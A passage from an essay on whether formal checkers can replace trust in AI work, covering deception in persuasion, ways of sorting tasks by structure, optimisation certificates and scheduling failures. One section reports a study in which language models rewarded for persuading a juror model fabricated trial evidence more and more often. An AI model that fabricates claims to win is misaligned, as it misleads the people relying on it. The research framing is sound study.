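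A checker could verify this example completely. Bayes's rule requires the judge's beliefs after the investigation to average to her prior belief, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor says nothing false and hides nothing, yet the judge convicts 30 innocent people whom a fully revealing investigation would have cleared.

Whether that is deception depends on the definition. The judge's estimate of 50% is correct. But she convicts the 30 innocent defendants, as she would if she knew they were guilty, and she would acquit them if she knew they were innocent. By the behavioural test from causal games, she therefore falsely believes them guilty. The prosecutor wants the convictions and doesn't share that belief, having designed the investigation without knowing who was guilty. All three conditions for deception appear to hold even though every report was honest.

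The difficulty is again in the inputs. The model assumes that speaker and listener start from the same probabilities, that the speaker knows what the listener wants, and that the listener reasons perfectly. Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) relaxes only the first assumption. In its example, a new prosecutor knows that the court convicts 40% of defendants but not how many are guilty. She can't work this out from the conviction rate alone, because that rate also depends on how earlier prosecutors designed their investigations. If they all designed them to win as often as possible, half of those convicted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants are guilty. If the investigations always revealed the truth, 40% are guilty.

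Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling unpredictable people by listing everything they might do and requiring the guarantee to hold in every case. That suits a robot that must keep its distance from pedestrians. But it could block almost all advice, because some possible listener would misunderstand even a sensible warning and lose money.

### Language models as speakers and listeners

Some researchers use a second language model to play the listener. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turns Bayesian persuasion into a test in which one model argues for a claim and another, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reports its position after each message. To check the listener model, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts, and the ratings indicated that its position shifted in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. A checker for advice would need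 stronger evidence showing that people would have changed their own minds in the same way.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai et al., 2026) makes one kind of dishonesty easier to define by limiting the evidence to a fixed list. It uses an existing set of 1,221 games based on trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model plays the prosecutor and has three turns to convince another model, playing a juror, using only a list of evidence from the case. A fabrication is any claim of evidence that the list doesn't support. For example, in the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the record mentions weeks of rumours about a phantom. The statement that no one reported seeing the phantom on the night of the killing is a fabrication, because nothing on the list supports it.

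Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a reward for shifting the juror's belief towards conviction. Against a juror who began at a 10% probability of conviction, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Honest techniques such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, so we can't tell from the size of a shift whether the speaker achieved it honestly.

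They also tested whether the prosecutor knew that its claims were unsupported. They took fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the model whether each was true. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications as true than earlier versions did, and models made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor. If the model's answers reflect what it believes, some of these falsehoods fail the third condition for deception, even though they misled the juror.

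Even with a fixed list of evidence, the check was not formal, because another language model, the same one that played the juror, decided which claims the evidence supported. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system third from the bottom of their eight grades. The chatbot that advises on the restaurant has no such list, since any fact about the friend, the street or the economy could be relevant.

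## How experts have sorted tasks by structure

Most consequential tasks fall somewhere between a nurse rota, which has exact rules, and advice about a friend's restaurant, which has none. Since the 1950s, researchers in management, planning and computing have proposed ways to sort tasks along this range. Most of them wanted to know which decisions a computer could take over, and these are not always the ones whose results a checker can verify.

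### Problems with a definite test

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and management research, gave a talk to operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like production and deliveries. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), calls a problem well structured if numbers can describe it, a definite function such as cost or profit measures success, and a known method can compute the answer. Managing a warehouse's stock can meet all three conditions. Drafting a sales policy is an ill-structured problem because the executive works mostly with words.

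Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Simon announced in the address that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about them. Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticised the speech.

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gives a longer list of what makes a problem well structured:

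1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every situation in between.
3. It can represent every move it might consider.
4. It can represent anything it might learn about the problem along the way.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's model predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
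6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

The requirements for a definite test, an accurate model and practicable computation closely match the three questions that determine whether a checker can replace trust. The other requirements concern the search for a solution, which a checker doesn't have to repeat. For example, Simon doubts that finding proofs in formal logic is well structured for every solver, because a person may get the idea for a proof from an analogy that nobody could have listed in advance. But a proof checker examines only the finished proof, so the source of the idea doesn't matter.

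Chess has an exact definition of the best move, but no computer can search far enough to apply it, so programs maximise an approximate score instead. Simon treats a single move as a fairly well-structured problem and a whole game as an ill-structured one, because the opponent's replies keep changing what the player has to solve. Controlling a robot is similar, because the robot's model leaves out most physical detail and the robot has to correct it as it goes.

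Designing an original house is further towards the ill-structured end. There is no definite test for a good house, and nobody can list every material an architect might consider, among which Simon includes ice and camel hides. The finished building also differs from the plans. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably didn't intend.

Architects break the job into parts. Once they have chosen the walls, they can use an ordinary calculation to size a heating system that will keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Simon finds the same pattern in a 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships. The First Sea Lord set the speed, range and armour in general terms, and specialists then worked on the engines, guns, torpedoes and other parts. About fourteen departments helped settle the final arrangements. Each had a fairly well-structured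 task, but the process as a whole met none of the six requirements.

Breaking up a problem this way helps a solver more than it helps a checker. Simon warns that later steps can undo requirements the design met earlier, and that some requirements may never occur to anyone. A checker can catch the first problem by testing the final design against every recorded requirement, but it can't test for a requirement that nobody wrote down. The Admiralty also needed round-table conferences to settle conflicts between departments, which could not have been resolved from any one department's specification.

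### Structure at different levels of management

In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) sort business decisions in two ways at once. One is by purpose, using three categories from the management scholar Robert Anthony. Strategic planning means choosing an organisation's objectives, management control means making sure it uses resources well to meet them, and operational control means making sure specific tasks get done.

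The other is by structure, which depends on three phases that Gorry and Morton take from Simon: noticing that a decision is needed, working out the options and choosing one. A decision is structured if known rules can carry out all three phases, semi-structured if they can carry out only one or two, and unstructured if they can carry out none. Gorry and Morton describe these examples for the two ends of the scale:

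| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Order entry; inventory control | Budget analysis; short-term forecasting | Tanker fleet mix; factory location |
| **Unstructured** | Project control with PERT/COST, a system for tracking tasks and spending; job-shop scheduling (which job goes on which machine, and when) | Budget preparation; sales and production planning | Mergers and acquisitions; new product planning |

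Inventory control had recently become a structured task. Gorry and Morton recall that a well-paid middle manager used to decide when to reorder parts and how many to order. By 1971 a formula did better on average for standard items. If a firm uses D units a year, pays K for each order and pays h to store one unit for a year, the cheapest order size is √(2DK/h). With 1,200 units a year, £50 an order and £3 for storage, the cheapest order is 200 units. Ordering and storage then cost £600 a year, compared with £750 for orders of either 100 or 400. Gorry and Morton expected more decisions to become structured as people understood them better.

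Gorry and Morton define structure in terms of making decisions, so a task they call unstructured can still be checkable. They put job-shop scheduling among the unstructured tasks because no good automatic method existed, but even in 1971 a simple program could have confirmed that no two jobs were scheduled on one machine at the same time. They are also inconsistent about how hard the task was, since they later say that designers knew how to make "at least very good decisions" in production scheduling.

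The structured strategic decisions have the opposite problem. Gorry and Morton expected simulation models to determine the best mix of tankers and pipelines for an oil company. A checker could confirm that a fleet was the cheapest in the model, but the model depended on forecasts of oil demand. Two years later, the 1973 oil crisis left many large tankers without cargo.

The grid also helps explain why routine tasks are often structured. In Anthony's *Framework for Analysis*, strategic planning sets the guidelines for management control, which sets those for everyday operations. Gorry and Morton say that operational control needs less judgment because managers have already defined its tasks, goals and resources. In the nurse rota, for example, managers have already set the minimum staffing levels.

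### Problems that change when people act on them

The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber went further than Simon in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), arguing that policy problems are "wicked", meaning different in kind from the "tame" problems of science and engineering. A chess player knows when the game is over, and a mathematician can tell whether an equation has been solved, but policy problems have no such stopping point. People judge their solutions as good or bad rather than true or false.

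Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. One is that a problem has no definitive statement, because the way people explain it suggests the remedy. People who blame street crime on too few police will propose hiring more, while those who blame a lack of opportunity will propose something else. Another is that a policy's consequences keep spreading for years, so no test of the policy is final. A third is that every attempt counts, because a city can't, for example, build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it.

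These properties would make a checker fail in different ways. If people can't agree on what the problem is, they can't write the specification. If the consequences never end, a world model can cover only some of them. But Rittel and Webber's sharp division applies better to whole policies than to their parts. Even in the dispute over closing a London maternity ward, a program could check the travel times.

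Simon, writing in the same year, saw no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and thought AI would need no new kind of method for ill-structured ones. This contradicts Rittel and Webber less than it seems to, because Simon was asking whether a machine could find a solution, while they were asking who could judge one. An AI might produce an excellent crime policy even if no one had a formal test to show that it was excellent.

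The computer scientist Meir Lehman sorted programs into three types in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980). An S-program, such as one that sorts a list, is correct if it meets a formal specification. A P-program addresses a real problem that people can only approximate, such as forecasting the weather, so users judge it by comparing its results with the real world. An E-program is part of the human activity it automates. Once people start to use it, they change what they do, so the program has to change too.

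By these definitions, the same rota software is an S-program in the scheduling contest, where the rules are fixed and only the score counts, but would be closer to an E-program in a hospital. Nurses might request more shifts off once they realised that the software granted such requests, and the penalty for refusing one would then no longer reflect how much they minded. Each rota would still pass its check, but the hospital would need to revise the specification.

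### The levels of guaranteed safe AI

The guaranteed safe AI programme needs both a world model and a safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The levels for world models run from 0 to 5:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | A chatbot that its makers test only by talking to it |
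| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings are opaque | A neural network that predicts how traffic will move |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Programs written by a language model to describe a system in terms of probabilities |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | An epidemic model that epidemiologists have checked in full |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A microprocessor with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification |
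| 5 | None, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | A list that is in the right order whatever happens outside the computer |

The levels for safety specifications run from 0 to 7:

| Level | Safety specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An AI released without any stated limits |
| 1 | A pool of human judges | People who rate a chatbot's answers |
| 2 | Ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | "Don't give harmful advice", with a language model as judge |
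| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A machine that provably admits nobody without the right credentials |
| 4 | Logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | "Keep two metres from pedestrians", with a network deciding what a pedestrian is |
| 5 | Specifications that AI assembles from parts people have audited | Driving rules drafted by AI, each part of which engineers have approved |
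| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A complete formal statement of safe driving |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None exists |

The probabilistic programs, the microprocessor and the login rule come from the paper, and the other examples are illustrations.

The scale for specifications combines how exact a rule is with how much it covers, and these can conflict. The login rule at level 3 is completely exact, while the pedestrian rule at level 4 covers a more complicated danger but fails whenever the network doesn't recognise a pedestrian. Some placements on the other scale are debatable too. Dalrymple and colleagues say that models built by hand, like those for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5. But unless someone has proved such a model sound against the laws of physics, the description of level 3 seems to fit it better.

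The levels rank methods rather than tasks, but the paper's examples suggest where some tasks would rank. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers of automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications. For a data centre that schedules many customers' programs, they propose a specification based on security, business agreements and legal limits on computing. For a self-driving car, they suggest a ranked set of rules and a smaller set that a backup system would follow if the car left the conditions it was designed for.

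Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious example is an AI that plans how to stabilise the climate. Its specification asks for a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, but the paper defines neither mathematically. The specification also omits how countries should share the costs, which governments would dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a single system can combine rigorous models of its own hardware with weaker models of society.

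They also describe the reverse of Simon's battleship, which had fairly well-structured parts within an ill-structured whole. Engineers may be able to specify safety for a whole self-driving car, such as never hitting anyone, even though nobody can specify exactly which camera images show a person. So a task can sometimes be formally specified as a whole even when one part of it can't be. But proving that the car is safe still requires some account of how often the camera system is wrong.

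### Verifiable without a formal specification

AI researchers now often sort tasks by verifiability, meaning whether a reliable test exists, whatever form it takes. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argued in 2025 that AI becomes easier to train on a task as the task becomes easier to verify. The post predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. It lists five properties that help:

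- everyone agrees which solutions are good;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can be checked at once;
- the test tracks the quality of a solution as closely as possible;
- solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

One task with all five is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. At the other extreme, someone can propose a new diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but testing it takes years.

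In *Verifiability*, another post from 2025, Karpathy argues that traditional software automates tasks people can specify, while modern AI automates tasks people can verify. For a task to be verifiable, an AI must be able to restart it, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Karpathy expects rapid progress in mathematics and coding, and slower progress on creative and strategic tasks. He also distinguished between specifying and verifying in a talk, according to an AI-written summary he posted in April 2026.

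Verifiability is a looser condition than having a formal specification. Wei says that an ordinary person can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, though writing its code takes engineers years. But someone clicking through the site wouldn't notice that it was leaking passwords. Automated tests can have similar gaps. A sorting program might pass a hundred test cases and fail on the next list, whereas a formal specification covers every list. Keles, a blogger on verification, notes that two people asked to test the same system would probably write different tests.

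Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include increasing the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure that time exactly and train an AI to maximise it, but the number doesn't show whether the videos were worth watching. Wei's fourth property requires only a close correlation between the test result and what people want. That may be enough for training, but a gatekeeper has to handle the cases where the test result doesn't match what people want.

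A task can also be formally specified but hard to verify, like finding the best move in chess. Verifying that one chess program usually beats another is much easier, because the two can play thousands of games. Governments can't replay a foreign policy crisis that way.

More recent work tries to extend training to tasks without a strict test. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (2026) says that checking answers by fixed rules doesn't naturally extend to fields such as law, healthcare, business and economics. Its method instead trains a model to make a reference answer more probable, so someone still has to supply a good answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses one language model to score solutions and pick the best, which is useful but doesn't prove that the chosen solution is correct. The method reached 78.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, and 73.3% on MedAgentBench,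 a test of medical tasks.

### Where the classifications agree

Most of these classifications place stock control and calculation near the formal end, and policy and business strategy near the other. Machine control is in between, because engineers can often write the safety rule but need a good model of the machine and its surroundings. Scheduling is harder to place, because Gorry and Morton classed it as unstructured, but a rota with agreed rules easily meets Simon's requirement of a definite test.

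The reasons for the ordering differ. Gorry and Morton call a task unstructured when there is no known procedure for doing it, and better AI can change that. Rittel and Webber argue that policy is hard because people disagree about what the problem is. A more capable AI wouldn't necessarily resolve that disagreement.

Progress since then shows the same difference. In 1973, Simon described chess programs as modest players and said that theorem provers usually failed on difficult theorems. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and AI systems now prove difficult theorems in a form that Lean can check. Both fields had exact rules from the start, and programs got better at finding good moves and proofs. Progress on mergers and new products has been different. An AI can now draft a detailed merger plan, but nobody has written a general formal test of whether a merger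 is a good idea.

All the classifications rest on examples and expert judgment rather than measurement. Lehman had measured how large programs grew from one release to the next, but those measurements don't show whether S, P and E are the right categories. Gorry and Morton call their examples "illustrative only" and assert, without counting, that managers' most significant decisions are mostly unstructured. None of these works tested whether two experts would independently put the same task in the same category.

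Wei comes closest to offering evidence when observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. This means the hard-to-verify tasks that would best test the law are the least likely to have a benchmark.

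## Certificates in scheduling and logistics

Formal checking works best in scheduling, routing and loading. The rules of these tasks are mostly arithmetic, and a short list of numbers can often prove that a plan is the best possible or that no plan exists. The proofs get much longer when the decisions have to be whole numbers.

### Proof by adding up the rules

Suppose a haulier is loading a lorry with x tonnes of timber and y tonnes of tiles. The lorry carries 4 tonnes. Timber takes one hour per tonne to load, tiles take three, and the crew has six hours. The yard has 3 tonnes of timber. A tonne of timber earns £300 and a tonne of tiles earns £200. In hundreds of pounds, the haulier wants to maximise 3x + 2y, subject to these rules:

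- x + y ≤ 4 (weight);
- x + 3y ≤ 6 (loading time);
- x ≤ 3 (stock);
- x and y are not negative.

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the score and all the rules use only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Loading 3 tonnes of timber and 1 of tiles obeys every rule and earns 11. The load is its own feasibility certificate, because anyone can put the two numbers into the rules and check that it obeys them.

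Doubling the weight rule gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8. Adding the stock rule, x ≤ 3, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so no permitted load earns more than 11. The optimality certificate is the list of multipliers for the three rules: 2, 0 and 1.

Finding the multipliers is a linear programme too, called the dual. It looks for non-negative multipliers u, v and w that give the lowest limit on the score:

minimise 4u + 6v + 3w, subject to u + v + w ≥ 3 and u + 3v ≥ 2.

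The two conditions ensure that the combined rules assign each tonne of timber or tiles at least the amount it earns. Any multipliers that meet both conditions therefore give an upper limit on the score, and the lowest such limit equals the best score, if there is one, by the duality theorem. So every linear programme with a best solution has an optimality certificate with one number per rule.

A similar method proves that no plan exists. Suppose customers have ordered at least 1 tonne of timber and 2 of tiles, or −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −2. Adding the loading-time rule, the timber order and three times the tile order cancels the variables and leaves 0 ≤ 6 − 1 − 6, or 0 ≤ −1. That is false, so no load can satisfy the orders. The multipliers 1, 1 and 3 are a Farkas certificate, named after Gyula Farkas, who showed that every contradictory set of linear rules has one. The certificate doesn't use the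 weight rule, so a lorry with a higher weight limit couldn't meet the orders either.

### When decisions have to be whole numbers

Unlike the haulier's tiles, which can be loaded by the half tonne, vans can only be sent out whole. Suppose a depot has three vans, and each pair shares a driver or a piece of equipment, so at most one van of any pair can go out. Let x, y and z each be 1 if the corresponding van goes out and 0 if it stays. The rules are x + y ≤ 1, y + z ≤ 1 and x + z ≤ 1.

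Only one van can go out. If we allow fractions, sending out half of each van satisfies every rule and gives a total of 1.5, so no set of multipliers can prove a limit below 1.5. This leaves a gap between the best solution, 1, and the best bound, 1.5.

One way to close the gap is to round. Adding the three rules and halving the result gives x + y + z ≤ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, it is at most 1. Another way is to split into cases. If the first van stays, the rule y + z ≤ 1 limits the total to 1. If it goes out, the other two have to stay, so the total is 1.

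Branch and bound, the standard method for such problems, does this systematically. The solver first solves the problem with fractions allowed. If a variable comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one where the variable is at most that value rounded down and one where it is at least that value rounded up, and repeats the process in each. It drops a case once the bound shows that nothing in it can beat the best plan found so far. The optimality certificate is the tree of cases, with multipliers at the end of each branch. It can be enormous, as the expected difference between NP and coNP suggests.

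People can also stop a solver early and use the gap between the best solution found and the proven limit. For the nurse rota with 1,695 penalty points, a proof that no valid rota scores below 1,600 would show that the rota is at most 95 points worse than the best one. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) shows that a valid certificate in the VIPR format proves either that no solution exists or that the best value lies between two stated limits.

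### Why solvers need a separate checker

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits, and they accept small violations of the rules. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025), a report on the open-source solver SCIP, points out that such solvers can't guarantee that rounding errors haven't affected the result.

Rounded multipliers can still give a valid, slightly weaker limit. Suppose a solver gives the haulier 1.999 instead of 2 for the weight rule. The combined rules then give 2.999x + 1.999y ≤ 10.996, where the left side is less than the real score by 0.001x + 0.001y. Since x is at most 3 and y at most 2, this difference is at most 0.005, so 3x + 2y ≤ 11.001.

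Solvers sometimes report false results. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes optimisation experiments in which the solvers' results had to pass a proof checker. The commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported solutions as optimal nine times, on four problems. A version of SCIP that avoids rounding by using exact arithmetic still gave four wrong results.

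Nobody has a realistic way to prove a large solver correct, according to *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023). Instead, the solver can write a proof log for each problem it solves, and a much simpler program can check the log. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a log format for problems with whole-number variables. Each step in a VIPR log must add up multiples of rules, round, or split into cases, and the van problem used all three. When the solver splits a problem, the log records each case as an assumption. A conclusion derived in both cases holds without the assumptions.

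VeriPB is a format for pseudo-Boolean problems, in which every variable is 0 or 1. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues explain in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* that it also lets a solver add rules that exclude some solutions, as long as the log proves that the best value stays the same. For example, if a depot has two identical vans, the solver might require the first to carry at least as many parcels as the second. This excludes many good plans, but swapping the vans in any of them gives an equally good plan that the rule allows. The VeriPB program fills in the details of a log, and the result is then checked by CakePB, whose code has been formally proved correct.

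One weak point is presolving, in which the solver simplifies a problem before solving it. Hojny and colleagues say that VIPR can't yet certify this step. SCIP's log proves that a solution is optimal for the simplified problem, and a second log confirms only that the solution is feasible for the original. If presolving wrongly discarded a better plan, both logs could still pass verification.

*RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for a closely related problem, in which an AI agent rewrites an optimisation model to make it smaller or easier to solve. In its small example, goods have to pass through two links in a row. The original model decides separately whether to open each link, while the rewritten model makes one decision for both. The models have different solutions, because the original allows one link to be opened without the other, which serves no purpose. But any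 solution of either model can be converted into a solution of the other that costs no more, so the two have the same best cost. RPX requires a certificate for the conversion in both directions.

Bai and colleagues tested RPX on AI-written versions of all 240 problems in MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark. RPX certified every version, with a median checking time of 0.312 seconds. In one case, the AI had reduced the number of non-zero entries in the model from 27.3 million to 138,331, and the check took 10.1 seconds. In a separate test, RPX rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates. RPX doesn't check whether the original model matches the problem as described in words.

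### Log size and checking time

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 1954, George Dantzig and colleagues solved it for 49 US cities and printed a proof by multipliers that people could check by hand. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a computer-checked proof for a far larger set of cities.

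Their tour has a length of 142,382,641. Applegate and colleagues used multipliers for 18,312 rules that every tour must obey to prove that no tour was shorter than about 142,381,678, which left a gap of less than 0.001%. They then split the problem into cases and proved that every tour in each case is longer than 142,382,640. All distances are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than theirs.

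Finding and proving the solution took more than 136 years of processor time. Checking the certificate took 568.9 hours, roughly one two-thousandth of that. The checker is 6,646 lines long, and the certificate is 32.2 megabytes. Checking the limits in all the cases took only 70 seconds, and nearly all the remaining time went to confirming that 826 unusual rules hold for every tour. Applegate and colleagues could have included proofs of these rules, which would have made the check faster but the certificate much larger.

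When a proof's log is too large to use, splitting the problem can make the proof checkable in pieces. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Chvátal's conjecture, an open question about families of sets. Exact SCIP had already settled the case of sets drawn from eight elements in about 5.2 days, but without a log, because the log would have exceeded a terabyte. Looney and colleagues divided the problem into cases that treat equivalent families as one, produced a smaller certificate for each case, and verified the certificates with VIPR's checker. This proved the conjecture for eight elements.

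VeriPB's overhead is now often modest. The extended abstract of *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* reports that logging adds a median of 2.7% to the running time of RoundingSat, a leading pseudo-Boolean solver. Fully verified checking takes a median of 1.43 times as long as solving, and 19 times as long in the worst case. For one version of another solver, Sat4j, the worst case is 338 times. In the experiments that caught Gurobi's errors, checking took a median of almost six times as long as solving, and 29 of 741 proofs could not be checked within ten hours.

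People can also check a VeriPB log inside Lean, so that the result becomes a theorem they can use in further proofs. Checking in Lean is slower. *PBLean* (2026) reports about 200 seconds for an example that CakePB checks in under a second.

Getting a trustworthy proof can take longer than checking it. Hojny and colleagues say that writing and checking a VIPR log takes no longer than solving the problem, but exact SCIP is about ten times slower than ordinary SCIP. With a two-hour limit on a standard set of problems, exact SCIP solved 161 runs to optimality, while ordinary SCIP solved 342.

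### Boston's school start times

Boston's school buses make several trips each morning, so schools start at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. Three schools that need ten buses each might share the same ten if they start an hour apart, but the city could need thirty if they all start at 8:30.

In 2016 Boston Public Schools held a competition to find a better way to plan its bus routes. A team from MIT won with an algorithm that assigns students to stops, joins the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* (Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues, 2020) reports that the algorithm helped the district cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, and that the district then used the method to plan new school start times.

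The plan the district released in December 2017 did well on the district's own measures. The share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. would have fallen from 74% to 6%, in line with medical advice that teenagers need later starts. The share of elementary school students dismissed after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33% to 15%. The district expected to save another $12 million a year. But 85% of schools would have had to change their start times, with a median change of one hour.

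Parents of young children objected most. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the plan would have moved start times at 17 elementary schools by two hours or more, and nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against it. Some schools would have let children out at 1:15 or 1:55 p.m., hours before most parents finish work. At one YMCA, after-school care for two children already cost more than $700 a month. WGBH's *parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) quotes a mother of five who could not afford the existing programmes and asked who would pay.

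The two sides also used different tests of fairness. The district had checked whether the time changes were related to race or income and found they were not. The Boston NAACP, a civil rights group, replied that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours, so the same change would hurt them more. Both claims could be true. A program could run either test, given the data, but someone has to decide which one the schedule should pass.

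Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he said the schedule would have met the district's academic goal but disrupted families more than the district intended. This is a specification gap. An optimality certificate would have proved only that no other schedule scored better on the district's measures, and the parents were not disputing that.

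Some of the objections could have become new rules. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, said no school's start time should move by more than an hour from one year to the next. A checker could easily test a schedule against that limit, and a solver could calculate how much of the savings the city would lose by adopting it. Wu also asked the district to be more open about the trade-off between staggered start times and transport costs. Chang had told parents that the district could not make meaningful changes without affecting most schools.

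Keeping the old schedule hurt people too. The teachers' union welcomed the withdrawal but said it would be difficult news for families who wanted later high school starts, and for schools that finished after 4:10. Chang had argued that the old elementary school times favoured white students. The district can use an algorithm to calculate the trade-offs in each compromise, but people still have to decide whether a later start for a teenager is worth an earlier one for a six-year-old.

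### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

A schedule can also fail when nobody disputes its purpose. In late December 2022, a winter storm forced Southwest Airlines to cancel almost all its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews were based. The disruption spread long after the storm passed. The airline cancelled 16,700 flights and stranded about two million passengers, according to written testimony to the US Senate from the president of the pilots' union (Murray, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*).

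Murray says that Southwest planned its recovery with two programs. One, the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but largely left out crews. The other, SkySolver, assigned crews separately, and its assignments could conflict with the Baker's plan. So the Baker could produce a plan that satisfied all its own rules but had no crews available to fly it. A checker with the rules for both aircraft and crews could have rejected such a plan.

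That would have required accurate data about the crews. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, says in his testimony *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that the crew software never stopped working. But flights were being cancelled at such short notice that staff couldn't keep the crew records up to date, and without current records the software couldn't reassign anyone. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports that SkySolver was good at planning future changes but could not record changes that had already happened. A proof that a crew schedule was optimal would have been useless if the schedule placed a pilot in Denver who was actually stuck in Phoenix.

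Southwest and the union disagree about the underlying cause. Watterson emphasises the storm's severity and the unprecedented number of late changes. Murray blames years of underinvestment, and points out that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble. That suggests the problem lay more in how Southwest used the program, and in the systems around it, than in the program itself.

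The airline made 517 flights without passengers to get aircraft and crews back into position, many on routes where it had cancelled passenger flights. It eventually cut its schedule by two-thirds for three days to reset, and returned to normal on 30 December. Murray gives an estimated cost of $820 million. The US government also imposed a $140 million civil penalty, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) later amended the penalty's terms.

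## Certificates and their limits in running electricity grids

Running an electricity grid is partly a scheduling problem, with rules set by physics as well as by people. Wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce as much as people use at every moment. Operators can write most of the rules as equations, and a computer can check a plan against them. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, although Spain's grid operator had checked its plan that morning and decided that it needed no more power stations.

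### Which power stations to run

Choosing which power stations to switch on, usually a day ahead, is called unit commitment. Let u(i, t) be 1 if station i runs in hour t and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(i, t) be its output. A station that can produce between 200 and 400 MW when it is running has this rule:

200 × u(i, t) ≤ p(i, t) ≤ 400 × u(i, t)

Other rules cover start-up times and reserves for unexpected shortages. The score is the total cost. Because u has to be a whole number, proving that a plan is the cheapest requires branch and bound, and operators usually stop once the gap is small. For example, if a day's electricity costs €50 million and the operator stops at a gap of 0.1%, a better plan could save at most €50,000. But two plans within that gap may switch on different stations, which matters a lot to the stations' owners.

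Deciding how much each running station produces is called optimal power flow. The operator can't choose which lines the power takes, because power divides among them according to their electrical properties. A plan therefore has to set the stations' output so that the resulting flows stay within every line's limit.

It also has to allow for failures. Under the N-1 rule, a grid must keep working if it loses any one element, such as a line or a power station. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, supply a town that uses 150 MW. Each normally carries 75 MW, which is safe, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 150 MW and overloads. The two lines can therefore securely deliver only 100 MW, and the other 50 MW has to come from a power station in the town, even if it costs more.

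A program can check the N-1 rule by simulating each failure in turn. A grid with 5,000 elements needs 5,000 simulations, but testing every pair of failures would take about 12.5 million, and every group of three nearly 21 billion. The rule keeps the number of simulations manageable by covering only single failures, on the assumption that separate failures rarely coincide. It offers much less protection when one failure causes the next.

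### Proving that no better power flow exists

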